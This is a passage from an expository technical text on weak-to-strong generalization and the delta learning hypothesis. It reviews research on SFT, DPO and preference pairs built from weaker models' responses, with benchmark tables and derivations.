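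Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how mistakes that a student can't fit turn into an improvement. They treat tasks where the answer is a number. Let $f^*$ be the correct function, $f_w$ the weak model and $f_s$ the student trained on its labels, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two functions' outputs. Under certain conditions,

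$$d(f_s, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

The student's error is smaller than the weak model's by at least the misfit, which measures how badly the student fits its training labels.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. We can picture each function as a point, with $d$ as the squared distance between points. In a simple example, the functions the student can learn form a straight line that passes through the correct function. The weak model lies off the line, 4 units from the nearest point on it, and that point is 3 units from the correct function. The weak model is therefore 5 units from the correct function, so its error is 25. Training moves the student to that nearest point, where its misfit is 16 and its error is 9, which equals 25 minus 16.

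The 4 units the student could not reproduce were all error, so it lost nothing by leaving them out. It kept the other 3 because it could represent them. If it could have moved off the line to the weak model's position, both the misfit and the gain would have been zero. The result requires that the student finds the best fit to the weak labels, that the correct function is among those it can learn, and that those functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Training only the last linear layer of a network meets the convexity condition. In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, the gain closely matched the misfit.

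*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss, which SFT also uses. The extension still requires convexity, or a combination of several strong models that approximates it. Fine-tuning all the weights of a language model on long responses does not obviously satisfy either condition, so the theory explains how a gain is possible but does not predict one in that setting.

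### Where weak supervision fails

Later research has found several limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the strong model must not train on the weak model's labels for too long. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) has the weak model learn from one kind of data and label another. With this shift, the labels usually bring out less of the strong model's ability.

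*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on where the gain comes from. The experiment used 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining, and trained each on preference labels from a model with about a billion weights. The earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not surpass this supervisor. Later ones did, and the improvement eventually levelled off. The supervisor was the same throughout, so the change must have come from pretraining.

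Yao and colleagues also found that a snapshot did better after weak supervision if a linear classifier could already predict the correct label from its internal activations. This fits the theory of Charikar and colleagues, which requires the functions available to the student to include one close to the correct function. Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen network. The theory applies best to this setup, but the setup also limits how many of the supervisor's errors a student can learn. Their experiments covered only judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

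Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, their student models' pretraining data probably included many of the tasks, in text written by people who could do them. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a newer vision model pretrained without classification labels, and the newer model still did much better than AlexNet. Second, pretraining on human text makes models good at predicting what people will say, so a highly capable model might copy human errors more easily than it copies a small model's errors.

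### Imitating a stronger model

In 2023 many developers did the opposite and fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses, hoping to match it cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT conversations shared online and other public collections of its output. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

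Tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving gave a different picture. Imitating ChatGPT's conversations broadly brought no improvement on any of the benchmarks, and sometimes made the student worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, the results were as follows:

| Student | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitating answers to similar questions |
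|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the student with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without special knowledge or much time missed the factual errors in these polished responses. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge, which adds to the doubts about win rates.

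The table also shows that imitation can teach a specific task. Even on that task, the students scored below ChatGPT, and using a larger base model improved scores more reliably than adding imitation data. This agrees with the weak-to-strong results, where the student's pretraining also did much to determine how well it could perform. A strong student trained on a weak generator's correct answers can usually produce them from what it already knows. But a strong generator's correct answers may depend on facts that a weak student lacks, so training on them teaches the student to guess. Gudibande and colleagues also raise this danger.

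### When another model's responses lower ability

SFT can also make a student worse at tasks unrelated to the training data. In 2026, researchers trained several post-trained models, including some from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, on other models' answers to generic chat prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and on multiple-choice questions answered with a single token, but some did much worse on mathematics problems that need a long chain of reasoning.

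Qwen models also lost ability when they trained on responses from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so copying a less capable generator can't fully explain the loss. The damage was also uneven across the network. When the researchers mixed another model's responses with different training data and labeled each in the prompt, the loss appeared only under the label for the other model's responses.

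Their tentative explanation is that the student takes on the other model's style of reasoning, in which it has had no practice. Reinforcement learning had taught these students to solve problems in their own manner, with their own habits of laying out and checking steps. Several results point this way:

- A small amount of SFT on chat responses that the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its score, though the responses had nothing to do with the mathematics tests.
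- Starting the damaged student's answer with a few words from its earlier self also helped.
- Training on lists of numbers from the other model did much less harm than training on its prose.
- Students that trained only on final answers, with their separate reasoning mode switched off, kept their ability when it was switched on again.

Because so little training repaired the damage, most of the ability must still have been in the weights. However, a 70-billion-weight Llama model recovered only part of its score when the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small added set.

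This helps explain why weak labels can improve a student while weak responses may not. A one-token label doesn't dictate how the student reaches it, whereas a long response also trains the student on the wording and order of every step. This is less of a risk for a base model, which has no established way of answering for the new style to displace. The risk is greater for a tuned student that already writes better than the generator, and SFT on the generator's responses gives it no signal about which of their features to ignore.

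## Training a stronger model on pairs of weak responses

Preference pairs show how a better response differs from a worse one, which SFT does not. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether this signal is enough to improve a student that already writes at least as well as the two models that generated the responses. This is claim (c), that a model can improve by training on responses no better than its own.

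### The two conditions

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$, meaning whatever measure of quality one wants to raise. The "delta" is the quality gap. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs that meet two conditions:

1. The preferred response is no better than what the student can already write, so SFT on it makes the student worse or at best doesn't help.
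2. Preference training on the pair still takes the student beyond the quality of the preferred response.

A student that starts at least as good as its preferred responses will be better than them after any improvement. To judge an experiment, we therefore need to know whether the student started at least that good and whether training improved it.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so one failed pair doesn't refute it. We also can't tell from one successful pair how common they are. Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which the next section explains.

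All of the DPO runs divide each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens. This is why they use $\beta$ values of 5 and 10, far above the usual 0.1.

### Responses from older models

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored several models' answers to each prompt. Geng and colleagues removed the answers from all models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B, and left Vicuna-33B, rated 1091, as the highest-rated model. They then paired the highest-scoring remaining answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one.

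The students were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rated 1103, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated 1176. Their scores are averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following:

| Student | Before | After SFT on the preferred responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

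SFT on the preferred responses lowered the larger student's score by 7.8 points, while DPO on pairs containing those same responses raised it by 0.6 points. The difference was largest on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The larger student started at 78.2 on that test and scored 59.9 with SFT and 81.1 with DPO.

It is less certain that the preferred responses were worse than the student's own. A rating describes a model's average answer, while the preferred response was the one GPT-4 scored highest out of several. The smaller student led Vicuna-33B by only 12 rating points, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons, so the response GPT-4 preferred could easily have been better than what this student would have written. The larger student's lead of 85 points, or about 62% of comparisons, is stronger evidence that the preferred responses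 were worse than its own. The drop after SFT doesn't prove that they were worse, because SFT on a stronger model's responses can also lower a tuned student's scores.

GPT-4 also did the ranking. The data therefore contained a strong model's judgement, even though it contained none of a strong model's writing.

### Counting bold sections

In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues measured quality by the number of bold section headings in a response, which they could control exactly. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with a fixed number of these headings and checked the count automatically. They then trained the same model on these responses and counted the headings it produced when a prompt asked for bold sections without giving a number.

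| Training | Average number of sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The model already wrote about six sections, so SFT on responses with three lowered the count. DPO that preferred those same responses over ones with two sections raised it to 81. The direction of the change depended on which response was preferred, and pairs with equal section counts had almost no effect. The increase was therefore not a general effect of DPO, which would have appeared with all three kinds of pairs.

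The responses became useless. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the trained model put nearly every word in bold. No pair in the data marked 81 sections as worse than 3, so the student had no training signal to limit the number of sections. Training on a gap between paired responses can thus move a student far past its preferred responses on one measure while its writing gets much worse.

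SFT also overshot its examples. A student that perfectly copied the nine-section responses would average 9 sections, but this one averaged 24.6. Geng and colleagues don't explain the result, though a small number of responses that kept adding sections could produce such an average.

### The student's own responses as the preferred ones

In the third experiment, the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated the preferred responses itself. Geng and colleagues had it answer 50,000 prompts at temperature 0 and paired each answer with one from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averages 57.8 on the same eight benchmarks. They always marked the student's answer as preferred. No preferred response was better than the student's own, so the first condition holds by design.

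| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses preferred to the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's responses preferred to its own | 63.2 |

The gain is only 0.4 points, but the order of the pairs again determined whether the score rose or fell. The two DPO runs used the same text, and their final scores differed by 1.1 points.

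SFT on the student's own answers lowered the student's score by 1.2 points, possibly because of overfitting. Poor examples can't be the reason, because the answers were exactly at the student's own level. This is further evidence that a drop in score after SFT does not prove that the training responses were weak.

### Replacing the strong models in the Tülu 3 recipe

The largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is Tülu 3 8B after SFT but before preference training. In the original Tülu 3 recipe, models as large as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers to form the pairs. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring cost about $10,000.

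They kept the student and the prompts, but took every preferred response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family. No judge saw the pairs. For their best dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. They then tested the students on eleven benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average of the preferred responses' generator | Student's average after DPO |
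|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models, most of them larger | 63.0 |

The best small-model data did as well as the original data, although GPT-4o rated the small models' preferred responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Several variations gave similar results. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of them, and the student trained on those labels averaged 62.9. Training with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model, gave 62.4. A different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 on the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 on its own original preference data.

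In the best dataset, the preferred responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 776, so the student didn't simply learn to write more. The rejected responses may have been longer because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

### Where the student really passed its generator

The result is less clear-cut than it looks from the averages. The generator Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 and the student started at 57.2, so this generator was no weaker than the student overall. The two also had very different strengths. In the table below, each cell in the last three columns gives the score of the generator that wrote the preferred responses, then the student's score after DPO.

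| Benchmark | Student before | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 63.1, 42.6 | 39.6, 40.9 | 41.6, 39.9 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 76.0 | 77.7, 83.4 | 75.7, 81.5 | 66.2, 79.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.5, 69.4 | 62.9, 68.8 | 59.7, 67.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.2, 57.7 | 50.6, 54.2 | 46.5, 52.1 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0, 78.6 | 76.5, 75.0 | 44.2, 72.5 |
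| AlpacaEval 2 (judged by a model) | 12.2 | 17.8, 36.1 | 18.7, 24.9 | 7.2, 15.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 90.5, 84.4 | 79.7, 84.7 | 83.0, 83.7 |

On MATH, the student trained on Qwen 3B's responses gained 11.4 points but still finished 20 points behind Qwen 3B. This gain needs no special explanation, because a student can learn from a model that is better at mathematics. The same applies to about 85% of the total gain, which came from the seven of eleven benchmarks where Qwen 3B outperformed the untrained student. On the other four, where the student was already better, it improved by 2.6 points on average, mostly because of IFEval.

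The Llama data gives a cleaner example on GSM8K. The generator scored 75.7, and training raised the student from 76.0 to 81.5. The original GPT-4o-judged data raised it only slightly more, to 84.2. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 76 has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The student and its generator therefore started level, and the student's 5.5-point gain is too large to be explained by the particular problems in the test.

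The Qwen 1.5B data is even cleaner, because this generator was 11.4 points worse than the student on average and was ahead only on MATH. Excluding MATH, the student improved by just under 1.4 points on average, with a gain of 3.8 on GSM8K, where the generator was almost 10 points behind. This is good evidence for both conditions, but the effect is much smaller than the jump from 57.2 to 63.4 suggests.

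AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects the comparison with the original Tülu 3 data. The student trained on Qwen 3B's responses won by 3.3 points on that benchmark, but without it both students average 66.1.

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, fell, however. The best student's average on three tests dropped from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so on this measure the preferred responses came from the worse model. That can't fully explain the drop, because the student trained on responses from Llama 3B and Llama 1B also fell, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. Training on the original data lowered the average to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared by all these datasets contribute to the drop.

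### How wide the gap has to be

To find out what makes a pair of responses useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between two models is the difference between their average scores.

The students' scores rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Both the original Tülu 3 data and the pairing of Qwen 3B with 1.5B lie above this threshold, which helps explain why they worked about equally well. The pairing of 1.5B with 0.5B did worse than expected from its gap, probably because its preferred responses were so much weaker than the student's own.

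Geng and colleagues compared the best student for each generator of preferred responses. Scores rose with the generator's quality until the generator was about as good as the student was before training, then changed little. The comparison favored large generators because they were paired with more smaller models, which gave more students to choose the best from. The 72B model was paired with six smaller models, and the 3B model with only two.

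SFT, by contrast, helped only when the generator was stronger than the student, and its gains grew as the generator improved. Even SFT on the 72B model's responses improved the student less than DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model. The student had already undergone SFT on text from people and GPT-4o, so it may have had little to gain from further SFT.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than before training. Both paired preferred responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 32B or the 14B model. During training, the student became less likely to write either response, which the DPO loss permits. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are far better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good writing. They do not establish what a pair needs besides a preferred response that is better than the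 rejected one.

### Are gains of half a point real?

Gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points are small enough that luck could produce them. Lambert reports how much a model's score varies when it takes the same test several times. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the standard deviation was 1.48 points. If all eight benchmarks were that noisy, and independent of one another, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard deviation of

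$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{1.48}{\sqrt{8}} = 0.74$$

This is too pessimistic, because GPQA is one of the noisier tests and the figure comes from reasoning models sampled at temperatures above 0. Even with half the noise, the standard deviation would be 0.37, and a gain of 0.4 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

Training also adds variation. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that scores after SFT varied noticeably with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Researchers also try several settings and report the best. Geng and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ in the UltraFeedback experiment. If all eight had been equally good, the highest score would still have been, on average, 1.4 standard deviations above their true level.

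The experiment with the student's own responses guards against this, because Geng and colleagues chose the settings using only GSM8K. Scores rose on six of the other seven benchmarks. If each score were independently as likely to fall as to rise, at least six would rise about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive at best, particularly because all seven scores come from one training run.

The 0.4-point and 0.6-point gains are therefore weak evidence on their own. Stronger evidence for a real effect comes from the reversed pairs, which lowered the score, and from the Tülu experiment, where the gains were between 2.1 and 6.2 points. Selection also affects the Tülu result, since 63.4 is the best of five seeds. It couldn't explain a gain of 6.2 points, but it could easily explain a lead of 0.4 points over the original data, even though the Tülu 3 developers also chose among seeds.

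### Other students and other pairs

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a newer student, Qwen3-8B, using generators that all scored below it. They took pairs of responses to GSM8K's training questions and labelled the larger model's response as preferred, for example Qwen3 4B's over Qwen3 1.7B's. Training on the best single pair of generators raised the student's average on four reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points. Training separately on three pairs and merging the weight changes raised it by 6.8 points.

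They also tried tasks in which the model searches for information in several steps. These tasks require a strict format, and DPO cut the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%, so they switched to ORPO, which adds an SFT term to the preference loss. Training on the best single pair then improved the student by 3.0 points, while SFT on the preferred responses of Qwen3 4B made it worse. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) also reports gains from weak pairs on reasoning tasks, and the developers of Olmo 3 have used pairs labelled by model size.

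Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset of responses written by many models and judged by a language model, and regenerated every response with a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks from 38.75 to 43.55. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 on average. Six other students, from several model families, also did worse with the single-pair data than with the original.

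Curci and colleagues blame patterns of length and formatting that reveal which generator wrote a response. In one pairing, Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's 82% of the time, so a student could learn to tell the two apart without learning what makes an answer good. Drawing responses from nine generators, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four students they tried.

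These results don't directly test the two conditions, because many of the preferred responses were probably better than the student's own. Some of the preferred responses came from models with 27 or 32 billion weights, while the students had between 1 and 8 billion. The results do show that a gap between two models of the same family is often not enough, and that the close match with the original Tülu 3 data doesn't hold for every student and dataset.

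### Wrong answers over worse ones

In an earlier experiment, Yao, Ding and colleagues went further and removed every correct answer from the training data (*Varying Shades of Wrong*, 2024). They chose tasks on which some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11.

They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama3-8B, discarded the correct ones and had GPT-4o score the rest from 0 to 5. They then formed pairs of wrong answers, kept the tenth with the widest gaps in score, and used DPO to train Llama3-8B on them. For comparison, they also trained it on pairs with a correct preferred answer. The table gives the share of correct answers:

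| Task | Before | Wrong over worse | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in linked facts | 55.5% | 58.4% | 80.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 29.2% | 15.3% |

On the shortest-path task, the model doubled its share of correct answers even though its training pairs contained none. The preferred responses were therefore worse than the model's usual output, which had been correct 14% of the time before training. On the factual task, pairs that included a correct answer helped far more than pairs in which both answers were wrong.

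Only part of the supervision was weak, because GPT-4o decided which wrong answer was better. Across all tasks and generators, it ranked the less wrong answer first about 71% of the time when it judged the gap between the two answers to be widest.

The test sets were also small. Each had at most about 62 questions, so if the model answered each question once, even the 15-point gain on shortest paths has a standard error of about 7 points. The gains of 1 to 3 points on the other two tasks could be noise. When Yao and colleagues ranked the wrong answers by their true distance from the correct one, without filtering for the widest gaps, the shortest-path score reached only 18.2%. That would fit the later finding that models learn more from pairs with wide gaps than from pairs with narrow ones, but with so few questions it could also be chance.

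## Why a difference between two responses can point beyond both

In some of the delta learning experiments, the student improved even though neither generator gave it a response better than its own. The mathematics of DPO may explain this. Suppose the better generator writes an excellent response 6% of the time and the worse one 2% of the time. A student that imitated the better generator would rarely write excellent responses. DPO depends on the ratio of these rates, which is 3, so it pushes the student to write excellent responses more often than it already does.

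### The ideal solution when two generators write the pairs

Suppose that, for each prompt, one generator with distribution $p_c$ writes the preferred ("chosen") response and another with distribution $p_r$ writes the rejected one. The pairs labelled by model size have this form.

Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. A pair with $a$ preferred to $b$ turns up with probability $p_c(a)\,p_r(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $p_c(b)\,p_r(a)$. The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the student's implied preference probability matches the share of them in which $a$ is preferred. The difference in implicit rewards must then equal the logarithm of the odds:

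$$\beta g(a) - \beta g(b) = \log \frac{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)}{p_c(b)\,p_r(a)} = \log \frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log \frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}$$

Giving every response an implicit reward of $\log(p_c/p_r)$, plus any constant, satisfies this equation for all pairs at once. Since $g$ is the log-ratio of the student to the reference model, the ideal student is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{p_c(y)}{p_r(y)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

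*What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves this result, and *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives a version for single pairs.

The derivation assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, and generators that together cover every response the student might write. It also assumes that the two responses are drawn independently, since otherwise the odds do not split into one part for $a$ and another for $b$. An annotator who compares the responses breaks this independence. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards fits all three pairs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO still has a single best solution for general preferences, but that this solution usually has no explicit formula.

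Now suppose that responses to a prompt are poor, fair or excellent, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Response | Rejected generator | Preferred generator | Ratio | Reference model | Student, β = 1 | Student, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Fair | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Excellent | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
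| Average score | 0.16 | 0.28 | | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The student starts well above both generators and moves further ahead. Ideal SFT on the preferred responses would instead lower its score to 0.28. At $\beta = 0.1$, the usual setting, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the ideal student writes an excellent response 99.6% of the time. Real students don't come close to that, which suggests that training stops far short of the ideal solution.

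The excellent responses come from the reference model. If it wrote poor responses 40% of the time, fair ones 60% of the time and excellent ones never, the student at $\beta = 1$ would improve from 0.30 to 0.38, but its probability of an excellent response would stay at zero. A real network never gives any response a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a million would still rise only to about 0.1% at $\beta = 0.1$.

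### When the better generator points the wrong way

A higher average score for the preferred generator does not guarantee an improvement. Let $u(y)$ be the score of a response and $w(y)$ its ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. The student's average score then changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(u, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses. The student improves only if, among the responses it already writes, the better ones tend to have higher ratios.

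Suppose the rejected generator writes poor, fair and excellent responses with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the preferred one with 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03. The preferred generator has higher average quality, 0.265 against 0.175, because it writes fewer poor responses and more fair ones, but it also writes fewer excellent ones. At $\beta = 1$, the average quality of the student from the table still rises slightly, from 0.45 to 0.46. A stronger student, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, falls from 0.78 to 0.65. The same pairs can therefore help a weak student and harm a strong one, so the average quality gap between the generators isn't enough to predict the effect of training.

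### Is the preferred response still a ceiling?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* draws a different conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the quality of the preferred responses fundamentally limits DPO, and that it is unreasonable to expect a model to produce much better ones. In its main example, $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so the reference model cancels out of the formula. The student then becomes an exact copy of the generator of the preferred responses.

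But the example depends on that value of $\beta$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,(\log p_c - \log p_r) + \text{constant}$$

When $p_r$ is the reference model, a $\beta$ of 1 moves the student exactly to $p_c$. A $\beta$ of 0.5 moves it twice as far in the same direction, past $p_c$, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 moves it ten times as far.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies another special case, in which the preferred responses come from the reference model itself. This is roughly the case when developers make the reference model by SFT on the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did for the dialogue experiment. The student then starts where ideal imitation would end, and DPO moves it away from the rejected responses. With the generators from the table, a student that starts as a copy of the preferred generator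 rises from 0.28 to 0.43 at $\beta = 1$. The formula is only a rough guide to the dialogue experiment, because the pairs there came from annotators' choices rather than from two independent generators.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* does show that better preferred responses help. Its experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt by quality. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst response was always rejected, raising the preferred one from "low" to "best" increased the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always preferred, replacing the worst rejected response with the second best lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. In another comparison, which held the quality gap roughly constant, better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but 0.7 to 2.8 on GSM8K.

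These results are in tension with Geng and colleagues' finding that the quality of the preferred responses matters little once it reaches the student's own level. The difference in benchmarks may explain some of the conflict, since the largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2. Neither finding shows that the preferred responses limit how good the student can become, because the benchmark scores don't compare the trained students' answers with those responses.

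*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also describes a setting where a ceiling does appear. If the current student keeps generating new rejected responses while the preferred ones stay fixed, DPO behaves almost like SFT on the preferred responses. The two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7 and 79.5 on GSM8K. The formula suggests that this happens because, once the student matches the preferred generator, both responses in each pair come from the same distribution and the training signal vanishes. In offline training, the rejected responses don't change as the student improves, so training can keep pushing the student past the preferred responses.

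### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

The ratio formula treats every response separately, as if the data could determine the result for each one. A real student has to generalise from a limited set of pairs, and it uses the same weights for all its responses. Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a simple model with shared weights, and prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student.

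Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. A model is a list of $d$ weights, which we can picture as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. It answers 1 if the inner product of its arrow with $x$ is positive or zero, and 0 otherwise. The correct answers come from an unknown arrow $\theta^*$. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and $\theta^*$:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{180^\circ}$$

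In their example, the student is 80% accurate, the better teacher 70% and the weaker teacher 60%. The corresponding angles are 36°, 54° and 72°, with cosines of 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31.

The training data always prefers the better teacher's answer $y_c$ to the weaker teacher's answer $y_r$, even when $y_c$ is wrong. Geng and colleagues use a simpler loss than DPO's, the log-probability of $y_r$ minus that of $y_c$. Each step changes the student's weights in the direction

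$$(y_c - y_r)\,x$$

so nothing happens when the teachers agree. When they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's answer. Averaged over many inputs, the steps add up to a straight line:

$$\theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta_r)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the student's starting arrow, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' arrows scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ grows with training. SFT on the better teacher's answers would turn the student towards $\theta_c$, which is 54° away from the true arrow $\theta^*$. But the difference between the teachers, $\theta_c - \theta_r$, has a component along $\theta^*$ of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28, which is positive because $\theta_c$ belongs to the better teacher.

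The difference also contains the teachers' errors, meaning the parts of their arrows at right angles to $\theta^*$. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the student and the two teachers, and $e_0$ and $e_\Delta$ for the error parts of the student (scaled to length 1) and of the difference. Training at first improves the student exactly when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle \;>\; 0$$

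The first term is the useful signal. It is about 0.096 in the example and shrinks as the student improves. The second term is large when the difference between the teachers reinforces an error that the student already makes.

Geng and colleagues assume that each teacher's error points in a random direction. In two dimensions, errors can lie along only one line, so they always reinforce or oppose each other. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the second term is close to zero. With the accuracies in the example, this error term would outweigh the signal for about a third of random teacher pairs in 10 dimensions and about 5% in 100 dimensions. Geng and colleagues prove that at least 90% of pairs help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

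### How much the theorem promises

The guaranteed improvement can be very small. If all the errors in the example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. Training about twice as far brings it back to 80%, and training forever would take it towards 57%, below both teachers. Geng and colleagues call the useful range a "sweet spot". Their loss has no reference model and never levels off, so it doesn't stop the student from overshooting. The bold-section experiment, in which a preference for three sections over two produced 81 sections, looks like an extreme case of the same overshoot.

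The student gains much more if the teachers make the same kinds of error, because shared errors cancel when one arrow is subtracted from the other. Applying the geometry to four arrangements, with the same three accuracies throughout, gives:

| Whose errors point in the same direction | Signal minus error term | Student's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.096 | 80.2% |
| The two teachers' | 0.096 | 87.4% |
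| The student's and both teachers' | 0.164 | 100% |
| The student's and the better teacher's only | −0.288 | 80% (before training) |

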